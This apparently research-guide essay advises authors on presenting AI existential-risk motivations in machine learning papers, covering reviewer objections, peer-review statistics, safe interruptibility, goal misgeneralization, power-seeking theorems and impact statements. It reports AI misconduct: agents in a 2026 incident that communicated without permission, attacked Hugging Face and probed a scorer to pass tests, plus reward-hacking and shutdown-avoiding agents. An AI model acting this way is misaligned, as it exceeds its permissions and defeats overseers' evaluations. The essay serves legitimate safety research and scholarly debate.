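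Growiec replies that his conclusion holds for almost any probability. This answers the complaint about subjective numbers, but it can make the argument resemble Pascal's mugging. In that thought experiment, a stranger promises an astronomical reward in return for your wallet, and even a tiny chance of getting it seems to justify handing the wallet over. Krueger warns that the case for existential risk can look like this to researchers. The suspicion would be deserved if the argument worked for any probability above zero, but Growiec and Prettner claim less than that. A referee might be satisfied with a table that gave the conclusion for a range of probabilities and showed where it stopped holding.

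### Undefined terms

This complaint is nearly always fair. Field's survey found that most machine learning researchers know little about instrumental convergence. Even familiar words such as "goal" are unclear when applied to a neural network.

In the ICLR version, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann use three conditions to define a system that plans towards internally represented goals. It must represent features of the world that it could affect, represent which actions would lead to which outcomes, and consistently choose the actions it predicts will bring about outcomes it favours. Their later preprint gives a one-sentence definition. The longer definition is less elegant, but it lets a reviewer ask for evidence on each condition separately.

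The team with the filing assistant could use a more exact criterion. For example, it might count the assistant as pursuing the wrong goal if it picks the last-opened folder in at least 90% of the tests where the user asked for a different one, and otherwise completes the task correctly. Reviewers could then argue about whether 90% is the right threshold.

Growiec's referee complained that the definitions lacked "actionable technical or institutional implementation pathways", which is a request for a solution. A term can be defined without one, as when doctors define a cure for a disease they don't know how to cure. An author who gets this comment could offer a test for whether a system is corrigible and say that nobody yet knows how to build a system that reliably passes it. The referee may still have had a point, since people disagree about what alignment means. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann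 call a goal aligned if it matches widespread human preferences about how AI should behave, and a reviewer could fairly ask whose preferences they mean and how to measure them.

### An implausible premise

Reviewers help authors when they name the premise they reject. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) sets out the usual argument in numbered steps to look for weaknesses in it. The first step is the claim that any given superhuman system is likely to be goal-directed. The reasons given include that goal-directed systems would be economically valuable and that training may produce them by accident. With a list like this, a reviewer can object to one step rather than to the whole subject.

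*Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap* accepts the claims by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann that models exploit flaws in their training rewards and that their goals carry over to new situations. But it questions why a system would acquire goals so broad that pursuing them threatens civilization. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann point to humans, who evolved to seek their neighbours' approval and now sometimes seek worldwide fame. The essay replies that humans are only one example. It also shares Thorstad's doubt that an agent with a use for some power would want enough to disempower everyone else.

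This objection is serious, and softer wording wouldn't answer it. The authors could argue for the premise or admit that they are assuming it. The team behind the filing study can answer more easily, because its measurements would still be valid even if no AI system ever developed a broad goal.

The complaint about irreversible takeover is also fair. Growiec answered it with a joke about film heroes who save the world, when he could have used his own argument. If the chance of a takeover is 1% and people would recover from nine takeovers in ten, the chance of a permanent takeover is 0.1%. If very small probabilities are enough for his conclusion, it may well still hold at 0.1%, and he could have added a paragraph to the paper showing whether it does.

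A reviewer who calls an argument "too extreme" or "science fiction" hasn't disputed a specific premise. Extreme predictions usually fail, so the reviewer can reasonably start out doubtful and ask for a stronger argument, but the author can ask in return which step the reviewer thinks is wrong.

### Distrust of the people behind the work

Many arguments about existential risk first appeared on LessWrong, a forum for the rationalist community, whose members try to reason more carefully and have long worried about AI. Some people distrust anything that comes from there. *Richard Ngo submits rationalist mythology as ICML conference paper*, a thread on a forum where people mocked rationalists, calls Ngo's paper religious myth in machine learning vocabulary, and a commenter approves of gatekeepers who keep "the barbarians" out. Nothing suggests that the poster or the commenter reviews for ICML,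 so the thread can't show how common this attitude is among reviewers.

The thread shows that technical language won't win over every hostile reader. Its author sees the academic wording as a disguise, and a commenter thought it made the paper's origins more obvious. Removing all mention of catastrophe could make such readers more suspicious.

Reviewers aren't supposed to know who wrote a paper, but Ngo's paper had been online under his name since the year before. A reviewer can still reasonably object to a paper's origins if it relies on unreviewed forum posts. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann criticise earlier writing on deep learning and misalignment as very informal. The best reply is to put the whole argument in the paper and cite reviewed work where it exists. If a reviewer objects only to whom the authors associate with, the authors can raise this with the area chair.

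Authors can be just as quick to attribute the other side's views to personal motives. One commenter on Krueger's original post suggests that AI researchers dismiss the risk because accepting it would mean their own work is harmful. That may be true of some researchers, but it doesn't help in a rebuttal, because a reviewer with a selfish motive can still be right. The same applies to Growiec's theory about editors who fear death.

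### How much a rejection proves

In 2014 and again in 2021, the NeurIPS program chairs sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees to measure how much decisions depend on who reviews a paper. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues reported the larger 2021 experiment and compared the two in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

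| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

In 2021, the two committees reached opposite decisions on 24 papers even though the members of each committee agreed among themselves.

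Cortes and Lawrence also looked at where the disagreement came from by splitting each score into reviewers' shared judgement of the paper's quality, the individual reviewer's overall harshness or generosity, and that reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. Once they had removed harshness, shared judgement and personal opinion each explained about half of the remaining variation (1.28 and 1.27 on their scale).

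A paper rejected at NeurIPS in 2021 would have had roughly a 15% chance of being accepted, unchanged, by another committee. The chance is probably higher for a paper that its reviewers liked. Random variation in reviewing could therefore explain why ICML rejected Ngo's paper and ICLR accepted it, though there are other possible explanations.

Authors also tend to be surprised by rejection. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that the median author gave their paper about a 70% chance of acceptance at a conference that accepted about a quarter of papers. An author who expected acceptance will look for a reason for the rejection, and can easily settle on a controversial sentence about extinction.

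None of this rules out prejudice against the motive, but such prejudice would be hard to detect. Suppose that mentioning extinction cut a paper's chance of acceptance from 25% to 20%. That would matter to authors, but an experimenter would need roughly 1,100 papers that mention extinction and 1,100 that don't to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

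Growiec's seven desk rejections look like stronger evidence. If editors desk-reject half of all papers and decide independently, the chance of seven in a row is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. If they desk-reject 70%, the chance is about 8%, which is only moderately unlikely.

But the decisions aren't independent, because all seven editors saw much the same paper. Suppose that half of all papers have a 90% chance of desk rejection at every journal, and the other half a 10% chance. The average chance is still 50%, yet about 24% of papers would be desk-rejected seven times in a row. Seven rejections do suggest that something about this paper put editors off. It could have been extinction, the theoretical approach, the choice of journals or the quality of the paper, and we can't tell which from the number of rejections.

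Authors who get an unusual number of desk rejections are also more likely than others to write about them. If 100 authors each sent a paper to seven journals with a 50% desk-rejection rate, there would be about a 54% chance that at least one of them got seven desk rejections, even if the journals decided independently.

Cortes and Lawrence point out that variation between decisions can stop a conference from consistently discriminating against one type of paper, which helps authors with an unpopular motive. If some reviewers always mark down a sentence about extinction, an author may do better with other reviewers next time. One rejection is therefore a weak reason to cut the sentence, but the same specific objection from three unconnected reviewers would be a good reason to rewrite it.

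### The charge of speculation after the incidents of 2026

When ICML rejected Ngo's paper, a reviewer could still reasonably regard unauthorised action by AI systems as mostly hypothetical, but that is no longer so. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three outside investigators described how AI agents under test at OpenAI communicated without permission and attacked another company, Hugging Face, even though the agents recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The investigators had to leave much of their analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, so the details may change, but the attack itself isn't in dispute.

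The incident supports one part of Ngo's argument in particular. He and his coauthors had predicted that models with some understanding of their situation would exploit flaws in how people evaluate them. According to METR, the agents were mainly trying to learn how an automated scorer worked so they could get a passing score on tasks that were often impossible.

The same detail limits what an author can claim. Wanting to pass a test is a narrow goal, and the essayist's question about why a system would acquire a broad one is still unanswered. Extinction would also require systems that could overcome determined human resistance, and nobody has observed such a system. The risk of extinction is still an inference from several premises, some of which are better supported than they were in 2023.

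The filing study could now cite the incident as evidence that AI agents sometimes competently pursue something their developers didn't want, but it would still have to connect misfiling to extinction.

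## Recasting the motive in neutral technical terms

If the team behind the filing study decides that nine pages are too few to connect misfiled documents to extinction, it can leave extinction out and present competent misfiling as a problem worth solving for its own sake. Safety researchers were already doing this a decade ago, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) explained why.

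### Accidents in an office

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) notes that public discussion had concentrated on extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with a badly specified goal. It argues that accidents can be discussed usefully without these scenarios, and that raising them can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". It considers it usually more productive to describe the risk through practical problems with current methods.

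"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines an accident, very broadly, as a case in which a designer had a task in mind but the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. The definition sets no minimum level of harm, so it covers everything from a broken vase to the loss of civilization. The paper then illustrates five research problems with a fictional office-cleaning robot.

| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
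|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster |
| Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away someone's phone because it can't keep asking what belongs to whom |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while trying out ways to mop |
| Distributional shift | Use habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

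Some of these problems came from people who worried about much larger accidents. Amodei and colleagues describe reward hacking as a generalization of "wireheading", in which a system takes control of its own reward signal. They credit the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with very advanced AI, with earlier work on wireheading "at a more philosophical level". They say their approach should be useful against both short-term and long-term risks. In the conclusion, they call small accidents a very concrete threat and larger ones harder to gauge but still worth preparing for. Their argument doesn't depend on the risk of larger accidents.

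A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned several such problems into small test environments for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. One of them made the example of the robot that disables its own vision into an experiment anyone could run. In Thorstad's description, an agent rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering.

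### The steps

The filing study can serve to show the whole method.

1. Start with the feared catastrophe. A very capable system pursues a goal that nobody intended, and people can't stop it.
2. Find a mechanism that the catastrophe depends on. During training, the intended goal and some other goal lead to the same behaviour, so the reward can't distinguish them.
3. Find a small instance in a present system. The assistant learns to use the last-opened folder because that was always the requested one.
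4. Define the instance so that other people can measure it. The 90% threshold for choosing the wrong folder would do this.
5. Motivate the paper by the instance. The introduction discusses lost documents.

Only the fifth step is about wording, and authors could easily reverse it. The second and fourth determine whether the result still has anything to do with the catastrophe. A catastrophe usually needs several mechanisms at once, but the author picks one and then writes a definition that may leave out what made it frightening. Authors can also take the first four steps and skip the fifth, as Shah and colleagues did when they demonstrated goal misgeneralization in existing systems and still mentioned catastrophic risk in the abstract.

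### Corrigibility becomes safe interruptibility

People who worry about losing control of AI want systems to be corrigible, so that the creators of a system can fix its mistakes or switch it off. A capable system might resist, because it can't achieve its goals if it is off. *Interruptibility*, a 2017 wiki entry by Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, describes interruptibility as the part of this problem that machine learning researchers can see from their own paradigm. The task is to let people interrupt an agent without the agent learning to avoid future interruptions.

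*Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 conference paper by Orseau and Armstrong, introduces the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. Going out for a box is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, which gives the robot a reason to stay inside, although its owners would rather it went out.

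They also construct a tiny environment in which an agent learns to avoid the off switch. At every step, the agent can take a reward of 0.9 in a safe state or 1 in a state where an operator may interrupt it. It values each later reward at half the one before. Without interruptions, the second choice is worth 2 in total (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on) and the first is worth 1.8. If an interruption succeeds at least half the time, the second choice falls below 1.75. An agent that takes interruptions into account will therefore always choose the safe state.

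Orseau and Armstrong want the agent to learn as though each interruption were the last. They don't change what it observes. When someone presses the button, they override its behaviour for a while:

INT(π)(a | h) = θ·I(h)·π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ·I(h))·π(a | h)

Here π(a | h) is the probability that the agent would normally choose action a after history h, and π_INT is the behaviour the designers impose, such as stopping. I(h) indicates whether an interruption is due, and θ caps the chance that it takes effect. Without this cap, an agent that people interrupt every time may never explore enough to learn the task. The agent is safely interruptible if, for any choice of I and π_INT, θ can rise to 1 on some schedule while the agent's normal policy still becomes as good, in the long run, as the best policy for a world without interruptions.

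This definition, unlike the general wish for a machine that lets people correct it, is precise enough to check existing algorithms against. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both estimate the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, even if the agent does something else, while Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent takes, so forced stops lower its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, given enough exploration in an environment where the agent can always get back to every state. Sarsa is not, but a simple change makes it so.

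The definition also leaves out a lot. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the operator has already given the agent "a correct reward function", whereas people want corrigibility largely because designers may get the goal wrong. They also treat the response to the button as part of the agent. A pressed button therefore works with probability θ by construction, and the model excludes systems that tamper with their own response. An agent that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again has no reason to disable the button, but it also has no reason to keep the button working.

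"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the larger worry one paragraph in its introduction. It notes that some people fear a "superintelligent" agent would resist shutdown, and offers as a counterexample a proof that even an ideal learning agent, too powerful for any real computer to run, can be made safely interruptible in deterministic environments. The proof shows that great intelligence doesn't by itself make resistance inevitable, but it doesn't show that the systems companies train will be safely interruptible.

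Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied long-term risks, but its announcement mentioned only making AI safer. In MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), the subject is "error-tolerant agent designs", a phrase that could also describe ordinary engineering work. Newspapers nevertheless wrote about Google's "big red button" for stopping dangerous AI, using a phrase from the paper's abstract.

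### Inner misalignment becomes goal misgeneralization

Inner misalignment is a worry about models that plan. To play chess well, a system has to search through possible moves and judge the results. If training produces a model that searches this way, the model has its own standard for judging results, which might differ from the one its designers used in training.

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, name this worry as their main inspiration and then set it aside. In their definition, an agent has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict its behaviour, regardless of whether it searches or represents a goal internally. This let them study the failure in agents that play simple video games, without a method for reading a goal out of a neural network. When they announced the work to other alignment researchers,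 they said they hoped their examples would convince people in the wider field that the problem existed.

By the time Langosco and colleagues published the paper at ICML in 2022, with "goal misgeneralization" now in the title, they had made the definition more formal. Suppose an agent produces a sequence of actions τ. One can calculate how probable τ would be if the agent were pursuing some reward function, averaged over many possible reward functions, and compare that with how probable τ would be if the agent were a mere device following a fixed rule:

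p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R)·η(R), summed over reward functions R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d)·η(d), summed over devices d

The weights η represent how plausible each reward function or device was to begin with. Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in a new environment, the agent earns little reward and p_agt is on average larger than p_dev. The authors computed both quantities in a small grid world. For the video games, they used the looser standard that a plausible wrong goal explains the behaviour.

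One of the games shows how far this recasting takes the problem from its origins. An agent in a maze collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only the chests earn a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the experimenters reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need. Koch and colleagues report that it sometimes even tried to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. The agent competently does the wrong thing, as the definition requires. But nothing in the experiment shows that it plans, understands its situation or would resist correction, and the argument for catastrophic risk depends on something like all three.

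Shah and colleagues tightened the definition in one respect by requiring that the system could have achieved the intended goal in the new environment, since otherwise the failure might be plain incompetence. They also chose toy examples that keep more of the original worry, including irreversible damage and competence that makes matters worse. In one, an agent rewarded for chopping trees became so skilled that it usually cut down every tree before it learned to let them grow back. When the experimenters set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and couldn't recover. In another, an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres by following an expert, and it kept following when the experimenters replaced the expert with a guide that took the wrong route. It ended up with a large negative reward, whereas standing still would have earned about zero.

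The ICML paper became more explicit about catastrophic risk between its 2021 version and publication. In the 2021 introduction, Koch and colleagues discuss agents that reach "arbitrarily bad states" but never mention AGI. The published version adds the passage on systems that escape human control.

### Instrumental convergence becomes a theorem about options

Alexander Turner, Logan Smith and colleagues took on the claim that power is useful for almost any goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, published at NeurIPS in 2021, they define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Thorstad gives their formula:

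Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward an agent could collect from state s onwards, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards. The E means an average over many reward functions, because nobody has specified the goal. A state gives an agent a lot of power if the agent could do well from there whatever its goal turned out to be.

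The proofs rely mainly on counting. Suppose an agent can either shut down or carry on and settle in one of two other states. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three states, and carrying on is best in four of them. With nine other states, carrying on is best nine times in ten. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if the options after one move include a relabelled copy of the options after another, at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour the first move as favour the second. Since shutdown normally leaves an agent in one state for ever, most reward functions make it best to avoid shutdown.

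The 2021 abstract cautiously presents power-seeking as something researchers disagree about and the theorems as a way to clarify the discussion. Further on, the authors conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". A sequel by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, accepted at NeurIPS in 2022, is much more direct. Its abstract opens by warning that if capable agents generally have incentives to seek power, they "will pose enormous risks, in addition to enormous benefits", and it ends with the possibility of real-world agents that seek power over people.

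Turner was already worried before 2022. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he said that an AI maximising an objective would avoid catastrophe only for "a very small set of objective functions". But he also gave a purely technical reason for writing the first paper. He had earlier designed an agent that does its task but is penalised for changing how well it could achieve various other goals. In tests, randomly chosen goals worked, and the agent would walk around a box rather than push it into a corner where the box would get stuck. He didn't know why protecting the agent's ability to achieve random goals also protected things people cared about, and he wrote the paper to find out. A neutral introduction to that paper would have stated this reason accurately but left out his other reason, the worry about catastrophe.

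### What the theorems don't reach

Thorstad's criticism of the power-seeking theorems is the most thorough check on whether this kind of translation preserves the original worry. He says the argument for catastrophe needs the claim that many intelligent agents would pursue power *to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity*, but the theorems establish a different claim.

Turner and colleagues prove that agents tend to keep their options open and avoid shutdown. Thorstad points out that this matters mainly at a later stage of the argument, as a reason people couldn't easily stop a system already trying to take over. It doesn't explain why the system would try. This gap is easy to overlook because Turner and colleagues use the word "power" for something much milder. In their sense, an agent that wants to save the whales has more power when it is in a better position to save them.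 The conjecture about resources could close the gap, but its authors give little argument for it. Thorstad cites work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow suggesting that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, since there would be fewer other agents to interact with.

He then challenges the theorem by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If the counting is sound, adding a Dreamland is therefore an easy way to make agents harmless. Replying that a sensible agent would see the states in Dreamland as much alike means giving up the counting, because the original result depended on treating every state as a separate source of reward.

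This is a strong objection to reading the theorem as a forecast. A defender could answer that the states an agent reaches by staying switched on differ far more than one counted sheep differs from the next. That seems right, but it is a claim about the world and about what agents value, and the theorem was attractive because it appeared to need no such claims.

Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Most rearrangements of a decent person's values would produce a criminal, but that doesn't mean the person narrowly avoided becoming one, because upbringing doesn't assign values at random, and neither does training. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), an earlier version of the critique, made the same point about designers, arguing that without assumptions about how people will choose rewards, a model can show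 at most that they should use some judgement.

The weakness comes from translating the argument into formal terms. Turner and colleagues could prove a general theorem because they made no assumptions about training, designers or moral understanding, but those factors would decide whether a real system tried to take over. The translation also let Thorstad identify exactly which step was missing, because Turner and colleagues had written down everything else. The informal argument moves from "power is useful for most goals" to "so most agents will seek it" in a single sentence, which makes the gap easier to miss.

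Thorstad is less convincing when he extends the criticism to goal misgeneralization. He argues that any current language model can explain why it would be a mistake to collect keys and ignore the chests. But a system can state the intended goal and still pursue another. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 recognised, according to METR's investigators, that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, and they carried it out anyway.

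Turner now agrees with part of the criticism, though for his own reasons. He thinks the 2021 paper makes a serious mistake by treating reward as a trained agent's goal. Reward shapes an agent during training, but the trained agent may pursue a different goal or may not maximise anything. He has added disclaimers to the paper, though he says he is still proud of it. He prefers the sequel, which drops the assumptions that agents behave optimally and can observe everything, and he considers it better for explaining power-seeking to the wider field. He was reluctant to publicise the sequel too, because he thought the usual worries about maximising agents were subtly misguided and that sharing the result would reinforce them. By September 2024 he was less pessimistic about technical alignment, and most of the risk he still saw came from misuse.

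The paper with the more alarming abstract has a lead author who already doubted the usual form of the alarm. The strength of a motivation statement is a poor guide to how well the result supports it, in cautious abstracts as well as alarming ones.

### What authors gain and where the work can drift

An exact definition lets people find flaws in an idea that they would have no reason to look for if they had only asked for an AI that doesn't wreck the world. To prevent side effects, Amodei and colleagues considered penalising an agent for any difference between the world's present state and its starting state, but saw that such an agent would also try to stop everyone else from changing anything. They then considered comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, but doing nothing can be disastrous for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box.

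Other people can also build on a definition without sharing the motive behind it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two training objectives. The usual one maximises average reward, so a wrong goal that fails only in rare situations barely reduces that average. The alternative minimises the agent's largest shortfall from the best possible result in any situation. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can persist under approximate training on the first objective but not on the second. In experiments, existing methods based on the second were more robust, although they didn't always find the policy the theory calls for. A reader who dismisses the idea of extinction from AI can still use all of this. Thorstad has no doubt that goals misgeneralize to some degree, and rejects only what people infer from it.

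But those experiments, eight years after *AI Safety Gridworlds*, were again in grid worlds. Grid worlds are useful because they take little compute and the experimenter knows exactly what the right behaviour is. The danger is that a field keeps improving its results on a simplified case because results are possible there, and nobody goes back to check whether the mechanism works the same way in the systems that prompted the worry.

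Definitions can also lead researchers to work on the wrong quantity. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising "empowerment", an existing measure of how precisely an agent's actions control its surroundings. An agent with one button that cuts the electricity to a million homes scores only one bit, because it can either press the button or not. If someone writes down everything an agent does, the agent scores the maximum, even if none of it matters. A team could therefore spend years reducing empowerment and still leave the agent able to cut the electricity.

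In the AXRP interview, Turner described two purposes for research on side effects. The practical one was to keep a robot from breaking things. The ambitious one was to let people safely give an AGI an imperfect goal, because the AGI would change little beyond what the task required. He had lost much of his enthusiasm for the ambitious purpose. Even if researchers found a reliable way to limit a system's impact, he expected competing companies to keep raising the limit. A grid world with one agent and a box does not include that competition. An author who had written only about the robot could carry on as before, and readers could not tell from the papers that the larger reason for the work had weakened.

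The filing team can guard against this by listing what the feared failure involves and checking which parts their instance has. Theirs has competence and a wrong goal that training didn't reveal. It doesn't yet have resistance to correction or irreversible harm. They could test for the first by having users object to the misfiling and measuring how often the assistant does it again, and for the second by including tasks in which it deletes the original after filing a copy. Both tests would interest a reader who cares only about documents. They would also make the study more useful to the people whose worry prompted it, whether or not the introduction mentions them. (Whether leaving the worry out misleads anyone is a separate question, about honesty.)

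### Which words the papers use

Authors who recast a problem often leave a trace of the original in the introduction.

| Paper | Abstract | Introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | "Unintended and harmful behavior" | Superintelligent agents, as a scenario the discussion doesn't need |
| Orseau and Armstrong, 2016 | An operator who presses "the big red button" | A "superintelligent" agent that may resist shutdown |
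| Koch and colleagues, 2021 | "Different risks" from the usual failures | Agents that reach "arbitrarily bad states" |
| Langosco and colleagues, 2022 | An agent that navigates to the wrong place | Human disempowerment |
| Shah and colleagues, 2022 | "Catastrophic risk" | A system that disempowers humanity |

The abstract usually states the motive more mildly than the rest of the paper, which makes sense if reviewers use it to decide whether to bid on the paper. But papers have not become steadily more cautious or more open over time. The two 2022 papers on goal misgeneralization differ more from each other than Langosco and colleagues' abstract does from anything written in 2016. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann's changes to their abstract also fit the pattern, although they may have made them to save space.

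The 2025 paper on minimax regret shows that neutral wording is still in use. Its abstract refers to "safe generalization" and to a "proxy goal" that agents may pursue instead of the designer's intended goal. The worst outcome it mentions is that an agent will behave in deployment as if it were pursuing the proxy. One abstract can't show how common such wording is, and this one concerns agents in grid worlds. Researchers who study language models may well choose differently, because a plain description of their experiments can already sound a good deal like the original worry, as when an agent breaks into another company's systems.

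## Where in or beside the paper to put the motive

Authors who worry about catastrophe tend to keep the abstract mild and use stronger language in the introduction. They could also explain their motive in the closing discussion, an impact statement, an appendix, or an accompanying blog post. These places have different readers and different amounts of room for an argument, so a sentence that seems reckless in the abstract may not bother readers later in the paper.

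### The main text

More people read the abstract than any other part, and many read nothing else. Reviewers and area chairs also bid on papers from their abstracts, so a motive stated there is the most likely to affect who judges the work. Readers treat an abstract as a summary of what the paper establishes. If the filing study's abstract mentions extinction, reviewers will expect the paper to support the claim, which experiments on misfiled documents can't do.

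The introduction is safer because readers expect it to explain why the problem matters. Reviewers have to read it, and mentioning catastrophe there commits the authors only to explaining how their problem relates to it. The filing team might write that its assistant kept its skills while pursuing a goal that training had failed to rule out, and that the same failure would be much harder to fix in a system that could resist correction. That takes two or three sentences with a citation. There is little room for more, since ICML allowed only eight pages for the main body in 2026, one fewer than NeurIPS.

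The discussion comes after the results, so authors can compare the failure they fear with the one they observed. If the tests showed it, the filing team could report that the assistant kept misfiling after users objected but never tried to stop anyone from correcting it. A sceptical reviewer will find this hard to call speculation. But by page eight most reviewers have probably decided how much the problem matters, and the discussion is easy to cut when a paper runs over the limit.

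### Impact statements and lay summaries

An impact statement covers what the work might do to society, not why the authors did it. The filing team might need to warn about a harm unrelated to extinction. Someone could exploit the assistant's habit, for instance by getting a user to open a shared folder just before the user asks the assistant to file something confidential.

The motive can also go in an impact statement, but there it becomes a stronger claim. The authors go from explaining their reason ("We did this work because we worry about extinction") to claiming an effect ("This work reduces the risk of extinction"), and a reviewer can ask for evidence of that effect.

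For its 2020 conference, NeurIPS required authors to write about the positive and negative consequences of their work. In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) sorted a sample of these statements into themes. The themes included how specific or certain authors were about consequences, the areas affected (such as bias, the environment, labour and privacy), and what authors recommended to limit the harm. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), which puts that sample at 300, covers all 1,898 statements from the conference and compares them by subject, country and type of institution.

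Catastrophe isn't among the areas that Nanayakkara and colleagues give as examples. This suggests that few authors mentioned it in 2020, but we can't tell how few. If 1% of all the statements had mentioned it, a random sample of 300 would have contained about three, which is hardly enough to make a theme. Searching the full set for words such as "extinction" and "existential" would give a better figure, but the statements were written before most researchers had used a capable language model.

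NeurIPS later replaced the statement with a checklist. Checklists can make authors consider a question, but they leave little room to argue that a small failure, such as a misfiled document, resembles a disaster. ICML had an impact statement by 2024, and that year it told authors to discuss any use of copyrighted data there. Reviewers used to reading about copyright in that section may be surprised by a paragraph on extinction, but they would have little reason to object to its placement. These rules change from year to year, so authors should check the current template before relying on the section, including whether it counts towards the page limit.

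ICML 2026 also advised authors on writing a lay summary, which describes the paper to people outside the field in at most ten sentences or 200 words. One of the three questions it suggests they answer is "What problem prompted you to start your research?" This comes closer to asking for the motive than anything in an impact statement. An author who was motivated by worry about extinction can say so here without claiming that the paper proves anything about it.

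### The appendix and the X-risk sheet

ICML lets authors add any number of appendix pages in the same file as the paper, which leaves room for a full argument about catastrophe, with definitions and replies to objections. But NeurIPS reviewers needn't read appendices, so they may score a paper's significance without seeing the argument. Reviewers who do read it can still object to it. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann put their account of how AGIs might gain power in an appendix.

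Hendrycks and Mazeika designed a form for this purpose in 2022. Their X-risk sheet has 15 questions about how a paper bears on existential risk from AI. Authors answer seven in writing and tick a box for each of the other eight that applies.

| Questions | Subject | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How the authors intend the work to reduce existential risk | Written |
| 2–3 | Which failures it affects directly, and which contributing factors it affects indirectly | Written |
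| 4 | A future scenario in which it could prevent sudden, large-scale loss of life, or failing that do a lot of good | Written |
| 5–8 | Whether the results are fragile, whether AI could ever do the task much better than people, whether the method relies on people being reliable, and whether it costs performance or money | Boxes |
| 9 | How it improves safety more than it improves general capabilities | Written |
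| 10 | How it could speed up general capabilities or bring existential risks closer | Written |
| 11–14 | Whether it advances ordinary capabilities research or skills that go with general intelligence | Boxes |
| 15 | Anything that needs clarifying or remains uncertain | Written |

Hendrycks and Mazeika ask authors to anticipate objections in their first answer, or to say what would change their minds. They also warn that no single answer determines whether a paper is relevant to existential risk.

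Questions 9 to 14 are the most demanding. A new method may make a model better at noticing unusual inputs but also more accurate at everything else. Any better model might then have brought the same safety gain, and the extra capability could itself be dangerous. Hendrycks and Mazeika call such side effects capabilities externalities. They ask researchers to measure both the safety property they care about and something that tracks general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. A method clearly helps if it improves the safety property and barely changes general capability.

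They apply this strictly. They point out that training a model on people's preferences about how it does its tasks can amount to making it smarter, because users prefer smarter models, even though it may look like teaching the model human values. They also divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (being as confident as the evidence warrants) and honesty, and advise safety researchers to leave accuracy to others.

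The filing team would find some of the sheet easy to fill in. For question 2, Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest several failures, including "AI misgeneralizing and aggressively executing wrong routines", which is almost exactly the team's subject. Question 12 is awkward, because its list of general capabilities includes "executing clear instructions". If the team proposes a way to stop the misfiling, it should tick the box, because the fix would also make the assistant better at following instructions.

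The team could still answer question 9 by testing the assistant on unrelated office tasks. If the fix cut misfiling from 90% of the relevant tests to 10% while success on the other tasks stayed at 70%, that would be good evidence of a specific safety gain. If success on the other tasks also rose, to 85%, the team might have just made the assistant better in general.

The boxes also count against changes in capability in both directions. Question 8 covers methods that make a system less capable or less profitable, since companies under competitive pressure may not adopt them, and Questions 11 to 14 cover methods that make it more capable. A method that ticks none of these boxes has to leave general capability roughly unchanged, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend for the most cautious researchers. But companies are most likely to adopt a fix that also makes assistants more useful, and the sheet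 gives it little credit for that.

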